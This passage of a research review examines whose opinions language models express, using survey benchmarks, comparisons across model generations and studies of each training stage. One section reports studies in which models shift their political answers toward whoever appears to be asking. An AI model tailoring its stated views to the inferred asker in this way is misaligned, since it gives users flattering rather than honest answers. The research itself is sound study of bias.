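If B conforms more, with a c of 0.75 instead of 0.5, B's weight in the average falls from 20% to 11%. The assistant becomes direct 81% of the time, and B's own writing becomes direct 63% of the time. B's preferences then have about half the influence that B's share of the data would suggest. This effect compounds, but it settles at a fixed level.

The experiment with Indian and American writers gives some reason to expect that some groups will conform to an assistant's style more than others. AI suggestions made up 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. But people who accept suggestions in a short paid task may not change how they write in the long term. Thejaswi and colleagues also assume that people's preferred styles never change, and they tested their results only in simulations. If people came to prefer the assistant's style, the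 original difference between the groups could disappear.

A company could test both halves together by randomly splitting users into two groups and giving each group an assistant with a different style for several months. It could then train one copy of the next model on each group's later messages, without the assistants' replies, and compare the copies. If they differed in the same direction as the original assistants, the style would have passed from one model to the next through people. Repeating the process would show whether the difference shrank or grew.

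## Whose opinions models express when tested

If the loop compounds, the opinions that successive models express should move closer to those of advantaged groups and further from everyone else's. Researchers usually look for such gaps by asking a model questions from an opinion survey and checking which group's answers it matches most closely. A few have repeated this test on several versions of a model, which can show whether the gap is growing.

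### Scoring a model against a survey

A survey gives the share of a group that chose each answer to a question. Researchers get comparable shares for a model by reading the probability it assigns to each answer, or by asking it the question many times and counting its answers. They then measure how far apart the two sets of shares are.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other. For N answers in a natural order, it is

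W = Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} |F(k) − G(k)|

where F(k) is the share of the group that chose one of the first k answers, and G(k) is the same share for the model. The score is 1 − W/(N − 1), so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the greatest possible difference. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal", the first of four options. A model that always answers "a fair amount", the second option, is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all", the last option, is three steps away and scores 0.

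In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model made by Anthropic whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. Because the question has only two answers, W is the difference between the shares. The table counts everyone who did not choose the economy as choosing democracy.

| | Chose a strong economy | Distance from the model | Score |
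|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.35% | | |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The model's answers are much closer to Americans' answers than to Russians', but they still aren't very close, because the model almost never gives the answer that four in ten Americans chose.

A low score can therefore mean that a model is too certain, even if it agrees with the majority. If a group splits 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.60, while a model that picks at random scores 0.90.

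### The first two studies

Santurkar and colleagues' test, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with the answers of 60 groups defined by characteristics such as age, income, religion and politics. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The answers of each of the 60 groups were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's answers were. All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attended religious services.

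The newest model tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. It expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than among Democrats. This resembles the preference collapse described earlier, in which training leaves only the majority's answer.

Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Their distance measure ignores the order of the answer options, so their scores cannot be compared with those from OpinionQA. The Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers more like Russians' than Americans'.

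### Country, religion, education and income

The most detailed recent test is by Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. They asked each question 20 times and took the model's most common answer. They then compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. A person's score on a question is

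1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / (number of possible answers)

and the researchers averaged the scores over questions, people and models. The table gives some of the gaps between groups. The last column converts each gap into points per question, as if every question used a scale from 0 to 10.

| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Gap in score | Points on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
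| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 | 1.0 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 | 0.6 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable on it | 0.039 | 0.4 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.1 |

Scores also rose with education, and were clearly higher for people with doctorates than for people with master's degrees. People in white-collar jobs scored higher than other workers, and unemployed people tended to score low. This is good evidence that recent models express advantaged Europeans' views slightly more closely than other Europeans' views.

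Some results don't fit that pattern. People on farms and in the countryside scored higher than people in big cities, and people who spent little or no time online scored above average. Results by age differed between models.

Countries might differ because some have more graduates or more religious people than others. To check, the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of characteristics. The differences between countries hardly changed, so a company could not remove them just by balancing its data for education and income.

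The results also depend on which questions researchers include. For most of the models, a person's country mattered much less on 21 questions about abstract values, such as the importance of tradition, than on the full set, which also covered topics like trust in the European Parliament. On questions about gay rights and gender equality, most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer, which Wightman and colleagues suggest may explain why religious people scored lower.

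### Politics and who seems to be asking

Most models lean left by American and British standards. *The Economist* gave 25 models questions from a survey of American voters in 2026, and their answers were far closer to those of Joe Biden's voters than Donald Trump's, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long excerpts from the article. xAI's Grok models were more centrist on economic questions but as liberal as the others on social ones. In Britain, the research group More in Common gave several chatbots a quiz that sorts the public into seven types. The quiz placed all of them on the left, according to the group's *The seven segments and AI*.

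The lean toward Democrats varies by question. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared six models with American survey respondents on 1,540 questions. Depending on the model, answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the questions, and at least as close to Republicans' on the rest.

The same study raises doubts about what such tests measure. The models' answers moved to the right when the prompt described the person asking as a conservative Republican, but only about an eighth as far to the left when it described a progressive Democrat. One explanation is that the models already answer an unidentified questioner as if that person were on the left, perhaps because the people who give political quizzes to chatbots often are. A conservative who has told ChatGPT about their politics may therefore get answers quite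 different from those in the published tests. The default answers still matter for most users, because they don't say who they are.

### Survey answers and real conversations

People rarely ask an assistant to choose from a list of opinions. When *The Economist* asked whether schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Claude gave the arguments on both sides and declined to choose. A multiple-choice test would record this as a refusal or push Claude into a choice it would not normally make.

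The list of answer options can distort the result. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, under some wordings, picked the option in the same position up to 92% of the time. It also cites a study that gave 14 models a values questionnaire and a set of situations to complete in their own words. The typical correlation between a model's two sets of results was almost zero (0.04). Researchers disagree about how forced choices skew the results. One study found that models' answers looked increasingly random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options, while another found that cultural leanings became stronger when models could answer freely.

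Tests without fixed options have also found political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn role-played conversations and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Scores changed little during the conversations.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) asked Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini for advice on ten personal dilemmas, in seven languages, and compared 840 replies with survey answers from ten countries. In most countries, the advice was more individualist than the local population. The average gap was 0.76 on the study's scale, with gaps of 1.85 in Nigeria and 0.82 in India. In Japan the advice was less individualist than the population (−0.43), apparently because the models followed an outdated stereotype of Japanese culture.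 The bias was largest on marriage and gender roles and reversed on authority at work.

Requests for advice on a family dispute are much closer than survey questions to what people usually ask assistants. The Nigerian result is therefore stronger evidence of a mismatch users might notice, although ten dilemmas are a small sample.

### From one generation to the next

The gap grew before ChatGPT's launch, but it has not grown steadily since then on the tests that researchers have repeated. The OpinionQA results include four successive OpenAI models. The first, davinci, had only pretraining, and the other three also had some post-training. The table gives their scores for two pairs of groups. A positive difference means the model was closer to richer people or to liberals.

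| Model | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more | Difference | Conservatives | Liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.801 | 0.777 | −0.024 | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.716 | 0.710 | −0.006 | 0.707 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.758 | 0.764 | +0.006 | 0.748 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.692 | 0.708 | +0.016 | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 |

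The opinions the models expressed moved closer to those of richer people and liberals at every step. Conversations with ChatGPT can't have caused this apparent compounding, because OpenAI released all four models before ChatGPT.

Some of the change may also come from models giving the same answer more consistently. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another support a policy. A model that expresses support half the time scores 0.90 with both groups. A model that expresses support every time scores 0.40 with the first group and 0.60 with the second, which creates a gap of 0.20 even though neither group's opinions have changed. The gap still matters to users in the first group, who now never get the answer most of them prefer.

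Tao, Viberg and colleagues published *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* in 2023 and later extended the study to five GPT models released between 2020 and 2024. They asked each model ten survey questions on subjects such as religion, abortion, trust and respect for authority. Social scientists use people's answers to these questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The researchers placed each model on the same map and measured its distance from 107 countries and territories.

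| Model | Average distance | One of the nearest countries | Distance from Jordan, the farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | Sweden (0.24) | 5.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | Australia (0.86) | 4.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | Netherlands (0.21) | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | Finland (0.20) | 4.10 |

The average distance rose sharply with GPT-3.5 Turbo and then fell almost to where it started. All five models leaned towards self-expression, and their positions on the other axis moved back and forth. The gap persisted, with GPT-4o still about twenty times as far from Jordan as from Finland, but it did not keep growing from one model to the next.

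Some of these movements could be noise. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test on 12 models from several countries and varied the tone of the instructions. A friendly or combative tone moved one small model by 2.4 units on the map, more than twice the largest difference between the averages in the table. Tao and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over ten neutral wordings for every model except GPT-3, but did not vary the tone.

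To judge whether a result was reliable, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

(variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / (variation between models)

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Questions with a ratio above 1 can't reliably distinguish one model from another, which is a good reason to doubt small differences between generations. It is a weaker reason to doubt that models in general lean Western, because if every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio would be high even though the lean was real. All ten models that answered enough questions to appear on the map were in its self-expression half.

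Didenko and colleagues had more encouraging results for comparisons between models. They asked 20 models to choose between two defensible options, and varied the role, the topic, the language and the randomness of the replies. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. A consistent change between two versions of a model on the same test is therefore more informative than a single score, which may mean little.

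Wightman and colleagues' data include newer model versions. The next table gives each model's average score and the spread of scores between countries (the standard deviation of the national averages). The spread is the better test of compounding, because a model can move closer to every country's opinions while still matching some better than others.

| Versions | Average score | Spread between countries |
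|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 0.591 to 0.581 | 0.0247 to 0.0249 |
| DeepSeek V3 to V4 | 0.611 to 0.608 | 0.0234 to 0.0231 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 0.703 to 0.745 | 0.0315 to 0.0205 |

The spread hardly changed for GPT and DeepSeek. For Claude it fell by about a third, but Opus 4.7 tended to answer in the middle of the scale, which can shrink the spread by itself. If most people in one country answer 3 out of 10 and most in another answer 7, a model that answers 8 scores 0.55 with the first country and 0.91 with the second. A model that answers 5 scores 0.82 with both. Claude may have become more neutral without expressing Bulgarian views any better. That might still be an improvement for someone who wants a balanced answer.

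These figures cover only countries, because the main results for income and education are averaged over all ten models. This leaves an important gap in the evidence on the central claim, which is mostly about class and nationality.

Scores on political tests have also both risen and fallen across model versions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured whether models treated matched requests from opposing political sides with the same tone and helpfulness. OpenAI's average rose from 41% for GPT-4 to 65% for GPT-5, fell to 43% for GPT-5.2 and was 57% for GPT-5.5. Claude's score rose from 37% for Claude 3 Opus to 52% for Opus 4.7. Gemini's fell from 63% for 2.5 Pro to 57% for 3.1 Pro, and Grok's fell from 68% for 4.1 Fast to 48% for 4.3. In the study of political audits described above, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same left-leaning score on a standard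 political quiz.

Other comparisons find either little change or changes too abrupt to come from a gradual feedback loop. A team led by the psychologist Mohammad Atari repeated an earlier international comparison with newer models, and with questions in Spanish, and got largely the same results, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In *The Economist*'s test, two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4 Flash, were far apart on the map of values, as the investor Tunguz (2026) points out. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models lean further towards the libertarian left, so a steady drift in that direction could come from companies building bigger models rather than from users.

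A model's home market does not reliably predict its values either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that Chinese models also express values closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's. If users' conversations were the main influence, models with mostly Chinese users would probably express more typically Chinese values. However, companies may have trained those models partly on English text or on the output of American models.

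Under the loop equation, the gap would stay about the same size if only a modest fraction of it returned through user data. It would also do so if the loop were strong but companies corrected for it before each release. These studies cannot distinguish the two explanations because they lack figures on how much user data went into each version. They also do not cover the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

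### When a higher score is misleading

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) shows why closing these gaps by training a model to match each group's survey results could be misleading. Most tests compare the answers to one question at a time (the marginal distributions) and ignore how people's opinions on different questions are related.

Suppose half of a population wants higher taxes, the other half wants lower public spending, and nobody wants both. A model that supports each policy half the time, independently, matches the population's support for each policy, but a quarter of the people it simulates want both.

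Williams and colleagues tested this on 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, conservatives and older people. They compared telling a small model, Phi-3 Mini, to answer as a member of each group with using OpinionGPT, a set of versions of that model trained on posts from Reddit forums where people answer questions as members of a particular group. For every pair of questions, they calculated whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. They then checked whether the simulated answers had the same pattern of correlations as the real ones.

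| Method | Agreement with the real pattern, by question | Agreement, by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained versions (OpinionGPT) | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Instructions alone | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Real answers with the links between questions scrambled | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two random halves of the real answers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The trained versions matched answers to single questions better but reproduced the correlations between answers less well, and neither method came close to the real pattern. The result may not hold for larger models, since Phi-3 Mini is far smaller than the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The correlations also cover only ten groups, and they describe differences between groups, not how any one person's opinions fit together. Still, a company that reported only how well its model matched single answers could claim progress while the model misrepresented how those groups' opinions relate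 to each other.

### Whether a model should mirror the public

Researchers also disagree about whether a closer match is desirable. Durmus and colleagues worry that a model favouring some countries' opinions could promote those opinions and make people's views more alike. Wightman and colleagues make a similar point about class, warning that assistants could reinforce the values of people who are already privileged.

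Santurkar and colleagues found many of the same gaps but are more cautious. They describe their test as a way to detect problems, and they warn developers not to treat it as a target. A model that matched the public exactly would also reproduce its prejudices, and no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. A company could probably raise some religious groups' scores in the European data by making its model less supportive of gay rights. Many people would object, including some members of those groups.

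It is also unclear what mirroring would mean for an assistant that talks to one person at a time. The assistant could match the survey by telling a random 41 of every 100 American users that a strong economy matters more than a good democracy, but this would help them no more than the random answers did in the dinner example. On questions like this one, describing the disagreement is usually more helpful than taking a side.

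Recent models can often predict how groups' survey answers differ, even when the models' default answers favour one side. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted how groups' answers would differ from the national figure and got the direction right about 79% to 83% of the time. Predicting individuals' answers is harder. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) told three older models to answer as particular people, and the models did only slightly better than chance.

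A religious user in Bulgaria may well want an assistant to describe her views on divorce accurately and to give advice she could follow without abandoning them. She may not need it to share those views. The usual survey scores measure agreement, so a company can't use them to judge the descriptions or the advice.

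## Which stage of training the slant comes from

A model could match graduates' opinions better than other people's because graduates wrote more of its pretraining text, judged more of its answers or send it more of its messages, or because the company's written rules favour views that graduates tend to hold. Researchers can't tell these causes apart from a survey score alone. To separate them, they mostly study open models, whose developers release both the finished version and the base model, which has had only pretraining. A few developers also release the training data.

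### Pretraining text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the training data of three open models, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right |
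|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

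Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones throughout the training data, most of all in the post-training data, although that contains less political text. The true imbalance may be larger, because when the classifier was tested on news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

The team then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers to statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. The answers of OLMo 3's base model had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining data, and the answers of the model after supervised fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.96 with the example answers used in that stage. The base model therefore already leaned in the same direction as the finished model.

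This is weaker evidence about causes than the high correlations suggest. The study covers only eight issues, and the four pretraining datasets agree so closely (0.96 on average) that a model's answers would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. The study also covers politics but not income or education.

An experiment with reward models gives better evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model to output a score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had compared two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. The one built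 on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

The pattern held for ten reward models and 54 wordings of the question. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The models they were built on differed in the same way. To show this, the researchers reversed the formula for how a reward changes a model. For any two models π₁ and π₂, the reward that would turn the first into the second is

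r(y) = β · ln(π₂(y) / π₁(y)) + a constant

where β is the penalty weight, as before. The researchers weighted this reward to ignore words that neither model was likely to use. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes of the two models.

They also trained their own reward models on identical data, starting from Llama and Gemma. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. More data made the gap smaller, and with about 100,000 comparisons the two were fairly close. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, remained different from both.

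Meta's reward models for its AI characters, including those that predict how users will react, also started from Llama 3.1, according to *CharacterFlywheel*. A model meant to predict what users like may therefore keep some preferences from pretraining. Companies have far more than 100,000 reactions to train on, so these leftover preferences probably matter most for unusual requests. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is also weak evidence of whether a model suits rich people better than poor ones.

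### Before and after post-training

In Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 tests of OpenAI's models, the opinions the models expressed shifted from those of poorer Americans towards those of richer Americans after post-training. This is the best-known evidence that post-training changes whose opinions a model expresses. OpenAI did not publish everything it had changed between those models, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of post-training was responsible.

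In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) examined nine open models at different stages of training, including four chat models built on Llama 2 or Mistral. In one test, the models had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which one player gives hints and a partner guesses the word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The base models were right only about 5% to 8% of the time, with little difference between dialects. The table shows how many percentage points two versions of Mistral gained from supervised fine-tuning.

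| Version | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

The model improved for everyone, but the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Preference training, the later stage, changed much less.

To compare opinions, the team used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in all seven chosen countries had answered. Llama 2's base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but after post-training it was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The base model was already slightly closer to Americans than to Jordanians or Chinese people, and post-training widened those gaps from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordanians and from 1.4 to 3.1 for Chinese people. The other models moved in similar directions, while their agreement with Germans and Australians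 changed little relative to Americans.

These models date from 2023, and newer comparisons show no common direction. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), post-training made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to put a person's own preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found small or moderate effects on most political questions, with some reversals. For example, two sizes of Llama 3.1 reversed their stance on stay-at-home parenting. If post-training always pushed models towards the same advantaged group, these results would probably be more alike.

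### Annotators

Little is public about who annotators are. OpenAI reported the demographics of the people who judged answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and they were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most creators of human-written preference data since then have published no such figures, according to Ryan and colleagues. The InstructGPT annotators also can't simply be called advantaged, because those in Southeast Asia may be well educated for their region but are not rich by American standards.

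The 2023 results are consistent with annotators influencing the models. According to Williams and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's tuned models agreed more closely with the demographic groups that the annotators belonged to. But this match comes from one company, and something else could have produced it, such as the example answers or the company's instructions to annotators.

Some models moved towards American opinions even though GPT-4, rather than people, judged the answers used in their preference training. Three of the four chat models in the study by Ryan and colleagues were trained this way. GPT-4 may have passed on preferences it had learned from OpenAI's annotators, in which case a few hundred people could influence models built by other companies.

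Annotators can change a model's opinions only if the answers they compare express different opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Supervised fine-tuning set the models' positions, often very early, and later training on two popular preference datasets hardly changed them. In most of the datasets' answer pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took much the same position and differed in tone, length or style.

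When the researchers deliberately wrote preference pairs whose responses disagreed, the outcome depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation strongly reinforced a position the model already held, but moved the model only part of the way to the opposite one. Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing because it penalised departures from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

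A similar comparison of Google's models suggests that supervised fine-tuning matters beyond small open models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), a Google DeepMind team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released versions. Both versions of each model behaved much alike on tests of refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas, and on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The team did not test political or cultural opinions and warns that the result may not hold for other companies' models.

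### Whose opinions reward models reward

The opinions built into reward models don't consistently favour advantaged groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models by having them score each possible answer to a survey question and converting the scores into shares. On OpinionQA, these shares were closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high.

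The method may explain part of this. A reward model that gives similar scores to every answer will produce nearly equal shares and appear closest to whichever groups are most evenly divided. With two possible answers, equal shares score 0.90 against a group that splits 60 to 40, but 0.70 against a group that splits 80 to 20. If less-educated Southerners are more evenly divided than other groups on these questions, weak reward models would seem to represent them well without learning anything about them. Most of the data also dates from the third quarter of 2024, when the models were already fairly old.

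A slant in the reward model may not reach the assistant. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train an assistant called Starling with 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries closely matched Americans' answers to a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93), but the finished assistant ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts rarely raised such questions, so the reward model could not change the answers. If so, users whose prompts a company reuses have more influence than it first appears, because their prompts determine which of a reward model's preferences affect the assistant.

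### Written rules

Companies' rules for model behaviour probably have the most influence where they require the model not to take sides. Post-training often makes models more neutral. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models using politicians' social media posts and found that the share of neutral responses rose after post-training, from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. The paper suggests that developers' efforts to make models politically neutral may explain the increase.

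*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gives examples of how post-training changed Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and continued a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege". After post-training, the model described the Medicare proposal and summarised arguments for and against abortion access. The base model could produce partisan text from either side, depending on the opening words.

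Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Across 84 prompts, post-training cut the range of scores along this direction by more than three quarters. But the direction was still there, and in earlier work Tam had produced partisan text by artificially strengthening it. The model's neutrality may therefore be fragile, for example when a user reveals their politics. The base model's scores are harder to interpret because Tam found the direction in the post-trained model.

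Web text and users' ratings seem unlikely to produce this habit by themselves, since much political writing takes a side and users sometimes reward agreement. A deliberate policy is a more plausible cause. How much it determines the answers is unknown, because these comparisons don't separate the rules, example answers and annotators' choices that are combined in post-training. Even annotators' rewrites of poor replies partly reflect the company's guidelines.

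A company with a neutrality rule must also decide which questions are open. It could reasonably treat equal rights for gay people as settled and tax policy as contested, and its model would then score lower on agreement with some religious groups, regardless of what its users had written.

### User conversations

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models on either WildChat, a set of real conversations, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised that share by 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15.

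The model trained on WildChat learned to imitate the replies in its conversations, which GPT-3.5 had written. The researchers attribute the model's neutrality on immigration to GPT-3.5, so that neutrality isn't evidence that WildChat's users are neutral. Training on conversations can therefore pass on the older model's positions, including any that came from OpenAI's rules, while the users contribute mainly the topics. The two datasets also differ in many ways besides the presence of real users, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of user data.

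Conversations that users shared may also have helped people who don't write in English. Ryan and colleagues found that about 13% of the examples used to fine-tune Tülu 2 were in other languages, although its developers had meant to train it on English. Most of those examples came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. After fine-tuning, Tülu improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, including Bengali, though most in English. On a separate question-answering test, it got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 fine-tuning examples. Zephyr, whose fine-tuning data was 99.9% English, got worse on that test in six of the nine languages.

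If conversations do carry their users' opinions into training, the model could exaggerate the majority's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups' majority answers differed, comparing groups by party, education or religion. They trained three base models on mixtures in which one group supplied from 0% to 100% of the answers. Agreement with group 1 was

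n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's answer. If the model copied the mixture exactly, a group that supplied 70% of the answers would score 0.70. On questions covered in training, the larger group scored above its share of the data with every training method, for education as well as politics. On other questions, the models moved in the same direction but less far.

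When the model reasoned before answering, most of the exaggeration disappeared, though the model still followed the larger group. This is encouraging because many current assistants reason before replying. The experiment also taught opinions much more directly than ordinary training on chats does, since every example stated an opinion and Liu and colleagues wrote 25 versions of each question. A request for help with a spreadsheet, for example, gives the model far less to learn about the user's views on religion.

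Opinions can also pass between models without any user involved. When the researchers trained smaller models on the output of these slanted ones, the smaller models picked up the slant, even from material that contained no explicit opinion questions. A company that uses an older model to write training examples for a newer one could pass on a slant, and someone comparing the two models might wrongly attribute it to users.

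### A test that would isolate user data

The cleanest test would be to train two models that are alike except for user data, then measure how well each fits different groups. Suppose the current model has a gap of 4 points between two groups. The company trains its successor twice, and the gap is 3.5 points with user data and 3 points without. In terms of the loop equation, d_{t+1} = a·d_t + b, the slant from everything else (b) is 3, and user data returns 0.5 of the old 4 points, so a is 0.125. If both stayed the same, the gap would settle at

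3 / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 3.4 points

and the loop would add about 14% to the slant from other sources. If the gap with user data were 7 points instead, a would be 1 and the gap would keep growing. This calculation assumes that everything user data adds depends on the old gap. Some of it might come simply from who the users are, which the company could check by repeating the test on later releases.

The company would also have to decide what replaces the user data. If nothing does, the second model has less training data and may be worse for everyone. If annotators' conversations replace it, the test compares users with annotators. Both versions would be useful, but they measure different things. The company should also train each model several times, because chance differences between runs could easily exceed half a point. That would be expensive for a large model, but the company could start with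 a small one.

Someone with access to the logs could instead compare successive releases. For each release, they would need to know how much user data went into each stage of training, which countries and languages it came from, and how the model scored on the same opinion test. For example, Microsoft does not train on Copilot conversations from South Korea, but Japan is not on its list of excluded countries. If successive models trained on the remaining conversations came to fit Japanese users better while their fit with Korean users stayed the same, user data would be a likely cause, provided that the amounts of Korean and Japanese text from other sources had changed about equally.

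Meta's experiments with hearts and with recent and older prompts were roughly the right kind, but Meta did not report whether the models' opinions moved closer to those of any particular group. Google DeepMind's comparison shows that a large company can also test separate stages of training on its main models. None of these experiments isolates the effect of user data on whose perspectives a model expresses.

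This evidence may be missing because the effect is small. Supervised fine-tuning seems to set most of a model's positions, companies often replace the replies in users' conversations, and neutrality rules may override whatever opinions remain. The gaps on repeated opinion tests have not grown steadily either. Alternatively, researchers may have been unable to look for the effect. Outsiders mostly study open models, which have no private logs behind them, and the companies that have the logs have little reason to publish an unflattering result.

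The first reading seems more likely for stated opinions on contested questions. The second is more convincing for tone, default assumptions and the kind of help a model is best at. Meta's experiments show that users' reactions and prompts can change an assistant's style quickly, and opinion surveys don't measure style.

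## Remedies that change the data and the training

A company can try to reduce a slant without knowing exactly where it comes from. It can collect judgements from people who are missing from its logs, give more weight to people it rarely hears from, train the model to do better for the group it serves worst, or let the model answer different people differently. Researchers have tried all of these, though mostly on small models and often with simulated users.

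### Collecting judgements from people the logs miss

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set a pattern for later work. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then chatted with some of 21 models, partly about their values and controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". A slider records how much better one reply is than another, which plain comparisons don't capture, as in the Pell Grant example. But people use sliders differently, so ratings are harder to compare between people.

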